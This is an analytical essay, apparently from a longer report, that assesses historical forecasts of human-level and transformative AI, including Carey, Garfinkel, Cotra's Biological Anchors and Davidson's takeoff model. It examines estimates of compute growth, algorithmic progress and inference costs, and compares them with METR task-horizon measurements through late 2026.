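For low estimates of the brain's computing power, this was clear in 2018. Training AlphaGo Zero had taken nine times the computation that a brain performs during childhood by Moravec's estimate, and the system could only play Go.

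### Garfinkel's opposite reading

Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Carey's at Oxford, argued that people were taking OpenAI's finding the wrong way round. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, starts from the point that nobody had learned anything new about what AI systems could do. They had learned only that it took far more computation to get there than they had supposed. The reasoning is easiest to follow as a formula:

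progress per year = doublings of compute per year × progress per doubling

OpenAI found seven doublings of compute every two years, where someone assuming Moore's law would have counted one. The observed progress was the same either way, so each doubling must have produced only a seventh as much progress as that person believed. The growth was also too fast to last, for the reasons Carey gave. When it slowed, so would progress, and Garfinkel expected people to be "underwhelmed by how far along we are when the slowdown hits".

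Garfinkel pointed out that people in other fields treat fast-growing inputs as bad news. Drug companies have spent exponentially more on research while the flow of new drugs has stayed about the same. He thought anyone who treats AI differently should explain why, and he sketched the best explanation he could think of. A forecaster would have to estimate the brain's computing power from independent evidence, show that developers would reach it before the money ran out, and show that reaching it would be nearly enough to train systems that do much of what people do. He doubted that anyone could do all three convincingly. Even if someone did, OpenAI's data would only shorten the time to the threshold, perhaps from ten years to five, without making the threshold any more likely to be right.

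The logic is sound, but it depends on people in 2018 having understood AI's abilities well. They had no scale running from image classifiers through Go programs to human-level AI. Someone surprised by the amount of computation could equally have concluded that the systems were more impressive than they had seemed.

Garfinkel also expected a slowdown "pretty soon". He was right about computation, whose growth in record runs nearly stopped and then resumed at a doubling every 5.2 months. By the formula, progress after 2020 should have been about two-thirds as fast as in the years OpenAI studied. But if computation actually doubled every six months before 2018, as Epoch AI's larger dataset suggests, progress should not have slowed at all.

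There is no comparable measure of progress before 2018, but there is one for the years since. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, where length is the time the tasks take people. This length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares this growth with that of OpenAI's total research computing, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, and finds that the two grew at nearly the same rate. On this measure, each doubling of computing yielded about one doubling of task length, with no sign over six years that the gain was shrinking.

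Whitfill and colleagues then asked whether the computation was causing the progress. In their model, task length depends on training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms, and researchers find better algorithms faster when they have more computation for experiments. If task length and computation both grow steadily, their growth rates must be proportional, so halving the growth rate of computation halves that of task length. To check the link, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose makers used the same methods for every size. Task length rose with training compute along almost the same slope in each family, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. It levelled off somewhat for the largest models, though less so after a correction for how well their developers had balanced model size and training data. Whitfill and colleagues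 do not regard two families as decisive evidence.

Their forecast is a modern form of Garfinkel's argument. OpenAI's spending plans imply that its computing will grow more slowly from about 2028. If so, the first AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. For AI that completes them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. The model does not count labour, including work by AI systems, as a source of better algorithms. If AI can speed up research without more computation, the delays will be shorter and may vanish.

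Garfinkel was right that progress depends on growth that cannot last, but he was early by at least ten years. When he wrote, the largest training runs still cost little enough that companies could multiply their spending a hundredfold. So far, developers have made up for the low returns he identified by spending more. His other expectation has fared worse. The record growth in computation paused as OpenAI and others were moving from the first GPT to GPT-3, yet few people who followed AI in those years were underwhelmed by its progress.

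### Whether AGI was more than six years away

Carey ended his post with a quick argument that did not depend on the brain. He asked whether AGI was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet, and argued that anyone who thought it was further away, in abilities, computation or research, should conclude that AGI was more than six years off.

The conclusion was correct. The six years from July 2018 ended in mid-2024, and in September 2026 Legg still thought it premature to call AGI achieved. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its index of abilities, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, so they were far from meeting Brockman's definition of AGI, which is outperforming people at most valuable work.

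The argument supported that conclusion less than it seemed to. AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero were five years apart, not six, so it showed that AGI was more than five years from October 2017, if progress kept the same pace. People also had only their own impressions to judge how far away AGI was. Someone who expected AGI in 2021 could have answered that AlphaGo Zero was already most of the way there.

Only the distance in computation can be measured. Another 300,000-fold increase, like the one from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, would bring the largest training run to about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Grok 4 used 3,100 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, which covers a little under two-thirds of that gap in factors of ten. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would close the gap in 2028. The number of years Carey had in mind passed long ago, but the gap in computation is still open. If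 computation is the better measure, AI has progressed faster since AlphaGo Zero than he had reason to expect, because we seem to have covered much more of the distance to AGI than two-thirds of such an increase would suggest.

AlphaGo Zero was also the wrong place to start measuring. In an appendix, OpenAI listed recent results that had needed little computation and said they "aren't material to our quantitative analysis". One was the transformer, a network design for translating text that Google researchers had published in June 2017. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total. The GPT models, Grok and nearly every other leading language model are based on that design. From the first transformer to Grok 4, training compute grew about 65 million-fold in eight years, a doubling every 3.7 months. That is almost OpenAI's rate, and it lasted longer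 than Brockman had predicted, but it was possible only because the transformer started so far below the record.

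## Biological Anchors, the successor of 2020

Carey had turned an estimate of the brain's speed into an amount of training compute and asked when someone could pay for it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around that step. She wrote the report, usually called Bio Anchors, between May 2019 and July 2020 and posted it that September with a warning that many of its numbers were still in flux (Cotra, *Draft report on AI timelines*, 2020). It is the best available test of whether the method works better when applied more carefully, because Cotra fixed most of the faults in the earlier forecasts and still seems to have set her date too late.

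Cotra asked in what year a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose many running copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described this change as the world economy growing about ten times faster than it does now.

### What Cotra repaired

Like Carey, Cotra priced the training run, not the machine that runs the finished program. She also replaced the fixed budget with a forecast of spending, added a term for better algorithms, and gave a probability for every year instead of a date. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, which summarizes the report, she made three assumptions about what developers could afford:

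- The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold fall.
- Spending on the largest run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country, the same ceiling that Carey had used.
- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years.

Cotra based the last rate mainly on one study of image classifiers, but lowered it because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative model than on a narrow benchmark. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

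### The anchors

The computation a transformative model needs is much harder to estimate than the computation developers can afford. Cotra estimated the requirement using six biological anchors and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | 10^32 | 15% |
| The genome | 10^33 | 10% |
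| Neural network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

The lifetime anchor extends Carey's childhood milestone to 32 years, which comes to about 10^24 FLOP at Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. Cotra's figure is ten thousand times higher, partly because engineers seldom match nature's efficiency and partly because a low figure would have implied that developers had probably already trained something transformative. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, used at least that much computation and was not transformative.

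The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight. They start from a network that does as much computation as a brain for each "subjective second", the time it takes the network to process what a person takes in during one second (three or four words, for a reader). The calculation is:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

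The middle term is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change in training has made the model better or worse. Cotra thought it could be anything from one second to 32 years, and divided that range into a short anchor of up to 17 minutes, a medium one of up to 12 days, and a long one covering the rest.

The short anchor's horizon, for example, averages about 32 seconds, and the report's median model needs 22 trillion data points. Multiplying these by Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain gives 10^15 × 32 × 2.2 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^29 FLOP. Cotra also assumed that 2020 algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, which raises the total to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, close to the figure in the table.

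The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, trained over a long horizon. The evolution anchor adds up the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm such as *C. elegans*. A total of 10^41 FLOP over some 600 million years works out to about 5,000 FLOP/s per animal.

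Together, these inputs gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had.

### The revision of 2022

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to 2040. She raised the probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put it at 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

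Her most important reason was that she now thought a model need only automate most of the work of AI research, because the resulting systems would soon help to automate everything else. She had previously pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. AI research also seemed to need only short horizons, which made the anchors that required less computing more plausible. She had also found that her starting price for computing in 2020 was nearly ten times too high, an error equivalent to about two and a half years at the rates she assumed.

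Faster algorithmic progress was not among her main reasons, although her assumption that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years was the one that most needed changing. One reader had heard from Jaime Sevilla and others that newer data pointed to a doubling time of one year, and asked under the post whether she still assumed 2.5.

### Scoring the growth rates

The blogger Scott Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). By his account, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, because training compute rose 3.6-fold a year and algorithms added a threefold yearly gain. She had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. Alexander thought she had been close on spending and chip prices, and that the smaller errors all shifted her forecast date in the same direction.

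Alexander drew on John Crox's 2025 report card, *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time*, but its numbers differ from his. Crox scores a later model by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, rather than Cotra's, and compares its assumed growth of 2.5 times a year with actual growth of about 12 times.

Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, the product of 1.32 from cheaper computing, 1.41 from spending and 1.32 from algorithms. Alexander's 3.6 may describe the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to rise faster. The actual growth rate is also uncertain. If training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, as Epoch AI now estimates, and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year. On any of these figures, Cotra's growth rate was far too low.

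### Davidson's extension and the date of 2030

Davidson's model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) keeps Cotra's framework but lets AI speed up its own development. As systems learn to do more tasks, they attract investment and take over part of the research on chips and algorithms. Davidson defined AGI as AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. He expected about three years to pass between AI that can do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of it. Crox reports that the model originally dated full automation of the economy to about 2040, and Alexander reports 2043 for AGI.

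Alexander wrote that putting Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030. Crox's report does not support this, because the growth rates were only one of two changes.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Effective compute grows 12-fold a year, not 2.5-fold | late 2034 |
| Training requirement falls from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 2032 |
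| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox got the 2030 date by averaging three scenarios, which put full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in about 2035. Lowering the requirement moved the date further than correcting the growth rate did.

The lower requirement is also much less certain. Crox guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and put their effective training compute at about 10^27 FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes a millionfold increase, which led Crox to a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in evidence. Most people's present forecasts depend on the same judgement of how good AI already was, so it is unsurprising that the updated model agrees with them.

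In Crox's fastest scenario, AI would automate every task by the end of 2026, which will not happen. In the central scenario, developers would train the leading models of 2027 in data centres costing about $10 billion, but Anthropic's site at New Carlisle cost $35 billion. When a reader commented that the estimates looked low, Crox agreed that the data centres would very likely cost more.

### Why the growth rate mattered more than the anchor

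GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, eleven orders of magnitude below the medium neural network anchor. Cotra's rates gain about 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, so closing the gap takes 28 years. With growth of 10.7 times a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, it takes under 11 years. As in the earlier forecasts, an error in the growth rate applies to every year of the wait.

The table starts from GPT-3's release in mid-2020 and holds each growth rate constant. It leaves out Cotra's ceilings on spending and prices, and her faster growth before 2025, which affect the dates in opposite directions.

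| Anchor | Cotra's rates (2.5 times a year) | Algorithms corrected to threefold (5.6) | Alexander's actual rate (10.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2032 | 2026 | 2024 |
| Short tasks | 2042 | 2031 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2044 | 2033 | 2029 |
| Medium tasks | 2048 | 2035 | 2031 |
| Long tasks | 2055 | 2038 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2043 | 2037 |

Correcting only the assumption about algorithms makes the medium anchor's date 13 years earlier, and correcting all the assumptions makes it 17 years earlier. Switching from the medium anchor to the short or long one changes the date by six or seven years at Cotra's rates, but by only two or three at the actual rate.

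Cotra also put 30% of the weight on figures below the medium anchor and 40% on figures above it, so the low and high anchors offset each other and the median had to fall within the medium anchor's range. Alexander found that removing the other five anchors barely changes the result.

The choice of anchor hardly affected Cotra's median, but only because she averaged over so many anchors. It did affect the rest of her forecast. At her rates, the dates implied by the anchors span 33 years, and nearly all of the 8% she gave to arrival by 2030 must have come from the anchors that required the least compute. Crox's experiment also suggests that the anchor matters, since lowering the requirement by almost four orders of magnitude brought Davidson's date forward by eight years.

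### The critics

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model was an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers will eventually be able to afford any anchor, even the evolution anchor. Alexander never fully understood this objection, since every forecast takes some background conditions for granted. Nostalgebraist chose the wrong parameter, because most of the recent growth in training compute came from spending, but was right that a model with hundreds of pages behind it could depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist also mentioned, almost in passing, that the algorithm estimate was another weak guess.

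Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that the model was overconfident because it treated the halving time of prices and the rate of algorithmic progress as single fixed numbers, and this criticism has held up best. Cotra spread her uncertainty about the requirement over 13 orders of magnitude but allowed almost none about the growth rate, where a modest error affected the forecast more. If she had allowed even a one-in-four chance that algorithms improved threefold a year, her probability for the early 2030s would have been much higher.

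David Schneider-Joseph objected to Cotra's 300-fold penalty for algorithms being less efficient than the brain, and Alexander passed on the objection in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra based the penalty on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that these would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. But the penalty was supposed to describe the algorithms of 2020, and twenty years of algorithmic progress changes the compute requirement about 250-fold at Cotra's own rate, or more than a billionfold at threefold a year. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence of how advanced AI was when she was writing.

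*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply by another critic, argues that cancelling errors are no defence. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, which have no obvious bearing on how humans evolved, and the reply argues that a method that produces such a figure gives little reason to trust its others. It also argues that estimating the compute requirement was the hard part, and that Cotra got it badly wrong. The criticism of the evolution anchor is fair, though that anchor had only a tenth of the weight. The claim that Cotra got the requirement badly wrong is premature, because nobody will know the requirement until someone trains such a model.

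According to the same reply, reasoning models changed the rules that Cotra relied on. These models, including GPT-5, perform better when they do more computation on each question. Alexander thought the effect was too small to matter across so many orders of magnitude. However, Cotra's model has no term for a system that improves when its owner spends more on running it.

In the comments on Alexander's article, *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, one reader suggested that social pressure had largely fixed the answer in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted other inputs if the algorithm term had pointed to an early date. Alexander answered that only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, which left her little room to choose. The commenter replied that she had plenty of room, since her 2022 revision shortened the forecast in about five other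 ways. Neither side can settle this from the report. Cotra listed pressures in both directions, including a reluctance to change her published view too much and friends who mostly expected AI sooner than she did.

### What can be scored before the event

Alexander says the corrected model's date of 2030 matches current expectations, though he acknowledges that AGI has not arrived. A model's agreement with the opinions of the people who updated it is weak evidence, and weaker when one of the new inputs came from their impression of current systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method in 2021, and the critic who declared him right and Cotra wrong was also judging by expectations. If progress stalls and transformative AI arrives in the 2050s, that verdict will be reversed.

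Events through December 2026 have not contradicted Cotra's probabilities. She put the probability of transformative AI before 2030 at under 8%, so she did not expect it by December 2026. Her 2022 revision gave about a 10% chance of arrival by around 2026. Any assessment of her forecast should also consider that *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), which defended it, called it a tool for informing forecasts rather than a complete forecast.

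The lifetime anchor can already be scored. Grok 4's training run, five years after GPT-3, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year, that was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times the lifetime anchor. The economy is not growing ten times faster, so the anchor was too low, as Cotra suspected when she gave it 5% weight.

The results for the other anchors are less clear. AI agents can now complete software tasks that take people hours, although developers trained the underlying models mostly to predict the next word, a task with a horizon of about a second. Alexander concluded from this that the shortest horizon is not enough for AGI, but it could equally support Cotra's later view that training does not need long horizons. The length of the tasks does not show which view is right, because the effective horizon measures how much data a training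 signal needs, not how long a task the finished model can do.

The largest runs of 2026 used a little over 10^27 FLOP, which converts to roughly 7 × 10^29 by the same method. That is less than a hundredth of the short-task anchor. At the recent rate of growth, developers will pass that anchor around the end of 2028 and the medium anchor in the early 2030s. If they pass both and the economy is still growing at its usual pace, the corrected model will also have failed.

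## Algorithmic progress, the term most forecasts left out

Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly about how fast algorithms improve, and most earlier forecasters did not estimate this. They treated the computation a task needs as fixed and asked when people could afford it. But researchers keep finding better network designs, training methods and data, which reduce the computation needed for the same result.

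Researchers measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance, such as a test score, and tracking the least computation any system has needed to reach it. If that amount halves, a laboratory can do with one chip what used to take two. This improvement multiplies any gain from more or better chips.

### Six domains and an image classifier

Evidence that software mattered was available by 2013. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), published two years before Grace's hardware forecast, compared gains from software and hardware in game playing, factoring, physics simulation, logic problems, optimization and machine learning. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades and Go programs about one handicap stone a year for three, with hardware accounting for roughly half the improvement in both games. Programs for mixed integer programming, a harder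 form of linear programming, had roughly doubled in speed each year on the same machines, while solvers for a standard kind of logic problem had improved by only 5 to 15% a year. The largest number factored had grown by 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but computing power had risen ten-thousandfold in that time, and Grace could not tell how much of the gain came from hardware.

Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. A forecaster who applied that ratio to AI would have shortened the predicted time to human-level AI by a third to a half. Grace warned that the figure was probably optimistic, because people tend to measure and publicize problems where progress is fast. Her 2015 comparison of computing costs with wages did not use the figure.

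Hernandez and Brown (2020), at OpenAI, made the first careful measurement of algorithmic progress in neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, they took AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, and retrained later classifiers until each one reached it. They calculated the computation each classifier needed by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the data. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had in 2012, because it took 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations in each. The computation required therefore halved every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an elevenfold gain over the same seven years.

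The 44-fold gain is approximate. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final score after 62 of its 90 training passes, and counting only those passes would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Progress was faster in translation, where a transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less computation. Hernandez and Brown also thought their method understated progress, because it counts only gains made after someone has reached the chosen level and so leaves out whatever AlexNet saved over earlier methods. Cotra based her slower rate for algorithmic progress mainly on this study.

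### Three times a year

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted an equation to the published results of about a hundred image classifiers instead of retraining them. They estimated that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed to reach a given performance every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scoring each by how well it predicted standard collections of text. A model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers add parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and training data. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data, which grow at a steady rate each year:

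error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

Training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so the growth rates of parameters and data add up to the growth rate of compute. In the preferred version of the equation, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of a little under three times a year, which people usually round to three.

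From 2014 to 2023, that rate compounds to a 22,000-fold saving, alongside a roughly millionfold rise in the computation that developers actually used. But Ho and colleagues found no saving as large as 10,000-fold in their data, so the total is an extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a wider interval based on updated data, from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The equation also wrongly assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the rate as much as nine times slower.

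Other methods give higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which some of the same researchers directly compared models of similar ability, gives a median of about tenfold a year, with a range from 2-fold to 400-fold, and calls the method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's own best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

### Easy tests and the frontier

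The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the performance level researchers choose. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that Hernandez and Brown's method can give answers about ten times apart. An old system can reach an easy level with a little extra computation, so a new system saves little, but it might never reach a hard level with any realistic amount of computation, which makes the saving look enormous. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the slow rate in Cotra's forecast to the use of AlexNet's score, which was an easy target by 2019.

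Prices follow the same pattern. Gundlach and colleagues studied the cost of running language models, grouping the models by their scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The price of reaching the top score band fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the bottom band fell only 1.7-fold.

Catching up with an ability that already exists is also easier than reaching it first. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) tracked the least computation needed to reach each of a dozen ability levels between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was 57-fold. Falls at individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and a commenter thought this spread suggested the method was unreliable. The commenter also said newer models may have trained for the tests, but agreed that threefold a year was too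 low an estimate for catching up.

Followers move so fast partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities for 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which had to exist first. A forecast of the first human-level AI therefore needs the rate of progress at the frontier, because using the catch-up rate would make the predicted date too early.

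### Whether better algorithms need more compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran a separate experiment to find out where the 22,000-fold saving came from. They trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the period. Together, the inventions reduced the compute needed only about eightfold, although multiplying their separate savings would have predicted 22-fold.

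Most of the missing gain seems to come from inventions that reduce computation by a larger factor as the training run grows. Before the transformer, many language models were LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time. A transformer needed about eight times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the two trends to a typical large training run of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, gives a 352-fold reduction. Another 3.7-fold came from the discovery in 2022 that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they used, and 2.6-fold from everything else. Together these multiply to about 3,400-fold, or 2.1 times a year from 2012. Counted from 2014, as Ho and colleagues did, the rate is nearly 2.5 times a year, so the two studies disagree less about the speed of progress than it appears from their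 headline rates.

They disagree about what the speed means. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that only about 9% a year is independent of scale. The rest is available only to developers who keep enlarging their training runs. Whether there is any progress at all can depend on the comparison. Transformers with a "mixture of experts" design, which use only part of the network for each word, improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs as training runs grow, but their advantage over ordinary transformers is a constant factor of two.

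The weak point of the 352-fold figure is that it extends a trend across five orders of magnitude, since the LSTMs in the experiment used less than 10^17 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap.

Studies with other methods also find modest gains from algorithms alone. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which covers only models that do not reason at length, attributes a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency to improvements that all developers shared, during a period when training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the training recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 in small runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold, but the newest data and recipe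 together cut it only about 15-fold compared with the oldest pair, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made much larger runs possible, which an experiment on small models cannot show.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the link with scale may have another explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their employers were paying for larger and larger runs, and they might look for other kinds of algorithms if compute stopped growing. Epoch AI notes that AI abilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little, probably because of better data, which gives this argument some support.

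If algorithmic progress depends on scale, the two omissions were partly the same mistake, because algorithms would have improved more slowly on the fixed budget the forecasters assumed. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain of only about 20-fold over the whole period at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold that ten years of Moore's law would give.

### Five years at three times a year

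A thousandfold gap takes 25 years to close if price-performance doubles every 30 months and nothing else changes. Now let better algorithms cut the requirement threefold each year. After five years:

- cheaper chips give 2 × 2 = 4 times more computation
- better algorithms give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 times more from each operation
- together they give 4 × 243 = 972 times more effective compute

The gap closes in five years instead of 25. The table shows what five years of progress would be worth at the other rates.

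| Study | What it covers | Saving per year | Five years equal this much more hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 times | 10 times |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions at growing scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 40 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 2.5 times | 100 times |
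| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 240 times |
| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 1 million times |

Even the original interval of Ho and colleagues runs from 18 to about 10,000 times. A known case falls near the lower end of the table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a program that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about six in this 600-fold fall in cost over seven years. The remaining factor of 100 works out to just under two times a year, for a level of ability that is now very easy to reach.

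### Computation spent on each answer

Forecasters also assumed that their figure for the brain settled how much computation a program would need to run. But reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, give better answers when they use more computation. On science and mathematics tests, the early ones gained about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have given, by an estimate that Epoch AI cites. Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the computation used, so each equal improvement takes several times more computation than the last.

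The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token, the unit of text that a model processes, fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Because reasoning models use far more tokens for each answer, Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of running a whole benchmark, which fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at models that any company can host, where competition keeps profits low, and divided out the falling price of chips. This left a fall of about threefold a year.

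The best models, meanwhile, have become 3 to 18 times more expensive to run each year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running one version of its o3 model on the ARC-AGI reasoning test. On GPQA-Diamond, progress at a fixed price was about half as fast as progress overall. A new ability therefore tends to be expensive at first and then become cheap. OpenAI described the same pattern for training in its 2020 summary of Hernandez and Brown's results.

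This changes the wage comparison that Grace used. If the first AI able to do a job cost a hundred times as much to run as the worker, and its price fell five- to tenfold a year, it would match the wage in two to three years. If the price fell only because chips got cheaper, at their recent rate, that would take about eleven years.

### How each forecast handled software

| Forecast | Treatment of software |
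|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 | Main unknown: he expected the date to depend on finding the right algorithms |
| Markram, 2009 | Ignored: a detailed copy of the brain would supply the program |
| Modha's group, 2009 | Ignored: it projected only the size and speed of simulations |
| Kurzweil, 2005 to 2012 | Assumed to keep pace, about ten years behind hardware |
| Eliasmith, 2015 | Assumed to keep pace: new behaviours would follow as neuron counts grew |
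| Sutton, 2015 | Main unknown: he gave odds for the date but no rate of progress |
| AI Impacts, 2015 and 2017 | Main unknown: it dated only the hardware |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Ignored: it counted raw operations and set efficient systems aside |
| Carey, 2018 | Ignored: he assumed a fixed learning efficiency, either a person's or AlphaGo Zero's |

Leaving software out can make a forecast too early or too late. If Cotra was right that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, brain-equivalent hardware would not have been enough that year. Algorithms would take a little over five years to close the gap if their efficiency tripled every year, or about twenty years at the rate Cotra estimated. If they kept improving after that, human-level AI would need less computation than the brain, and a date based on the brain's computing power would be too late.

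## Where the predicted dates stand in December 2026

Several dates that forecasters set between 2009 and 2018 have passed, including 2025, which Legg considered the most likely year for human-level AI. Whether those forecasts failed depends on what AI can do today and on what each forecaster meant by human-level.

### What AI can do

The best-known measure of AI ability is METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI agents complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates it by timing paid professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, giving AI agents the same tasks, and fitting a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another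 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026, using longer and more open-ended tasks because the old set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

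The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tenfold increases in task time differ in difficulty, with going from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

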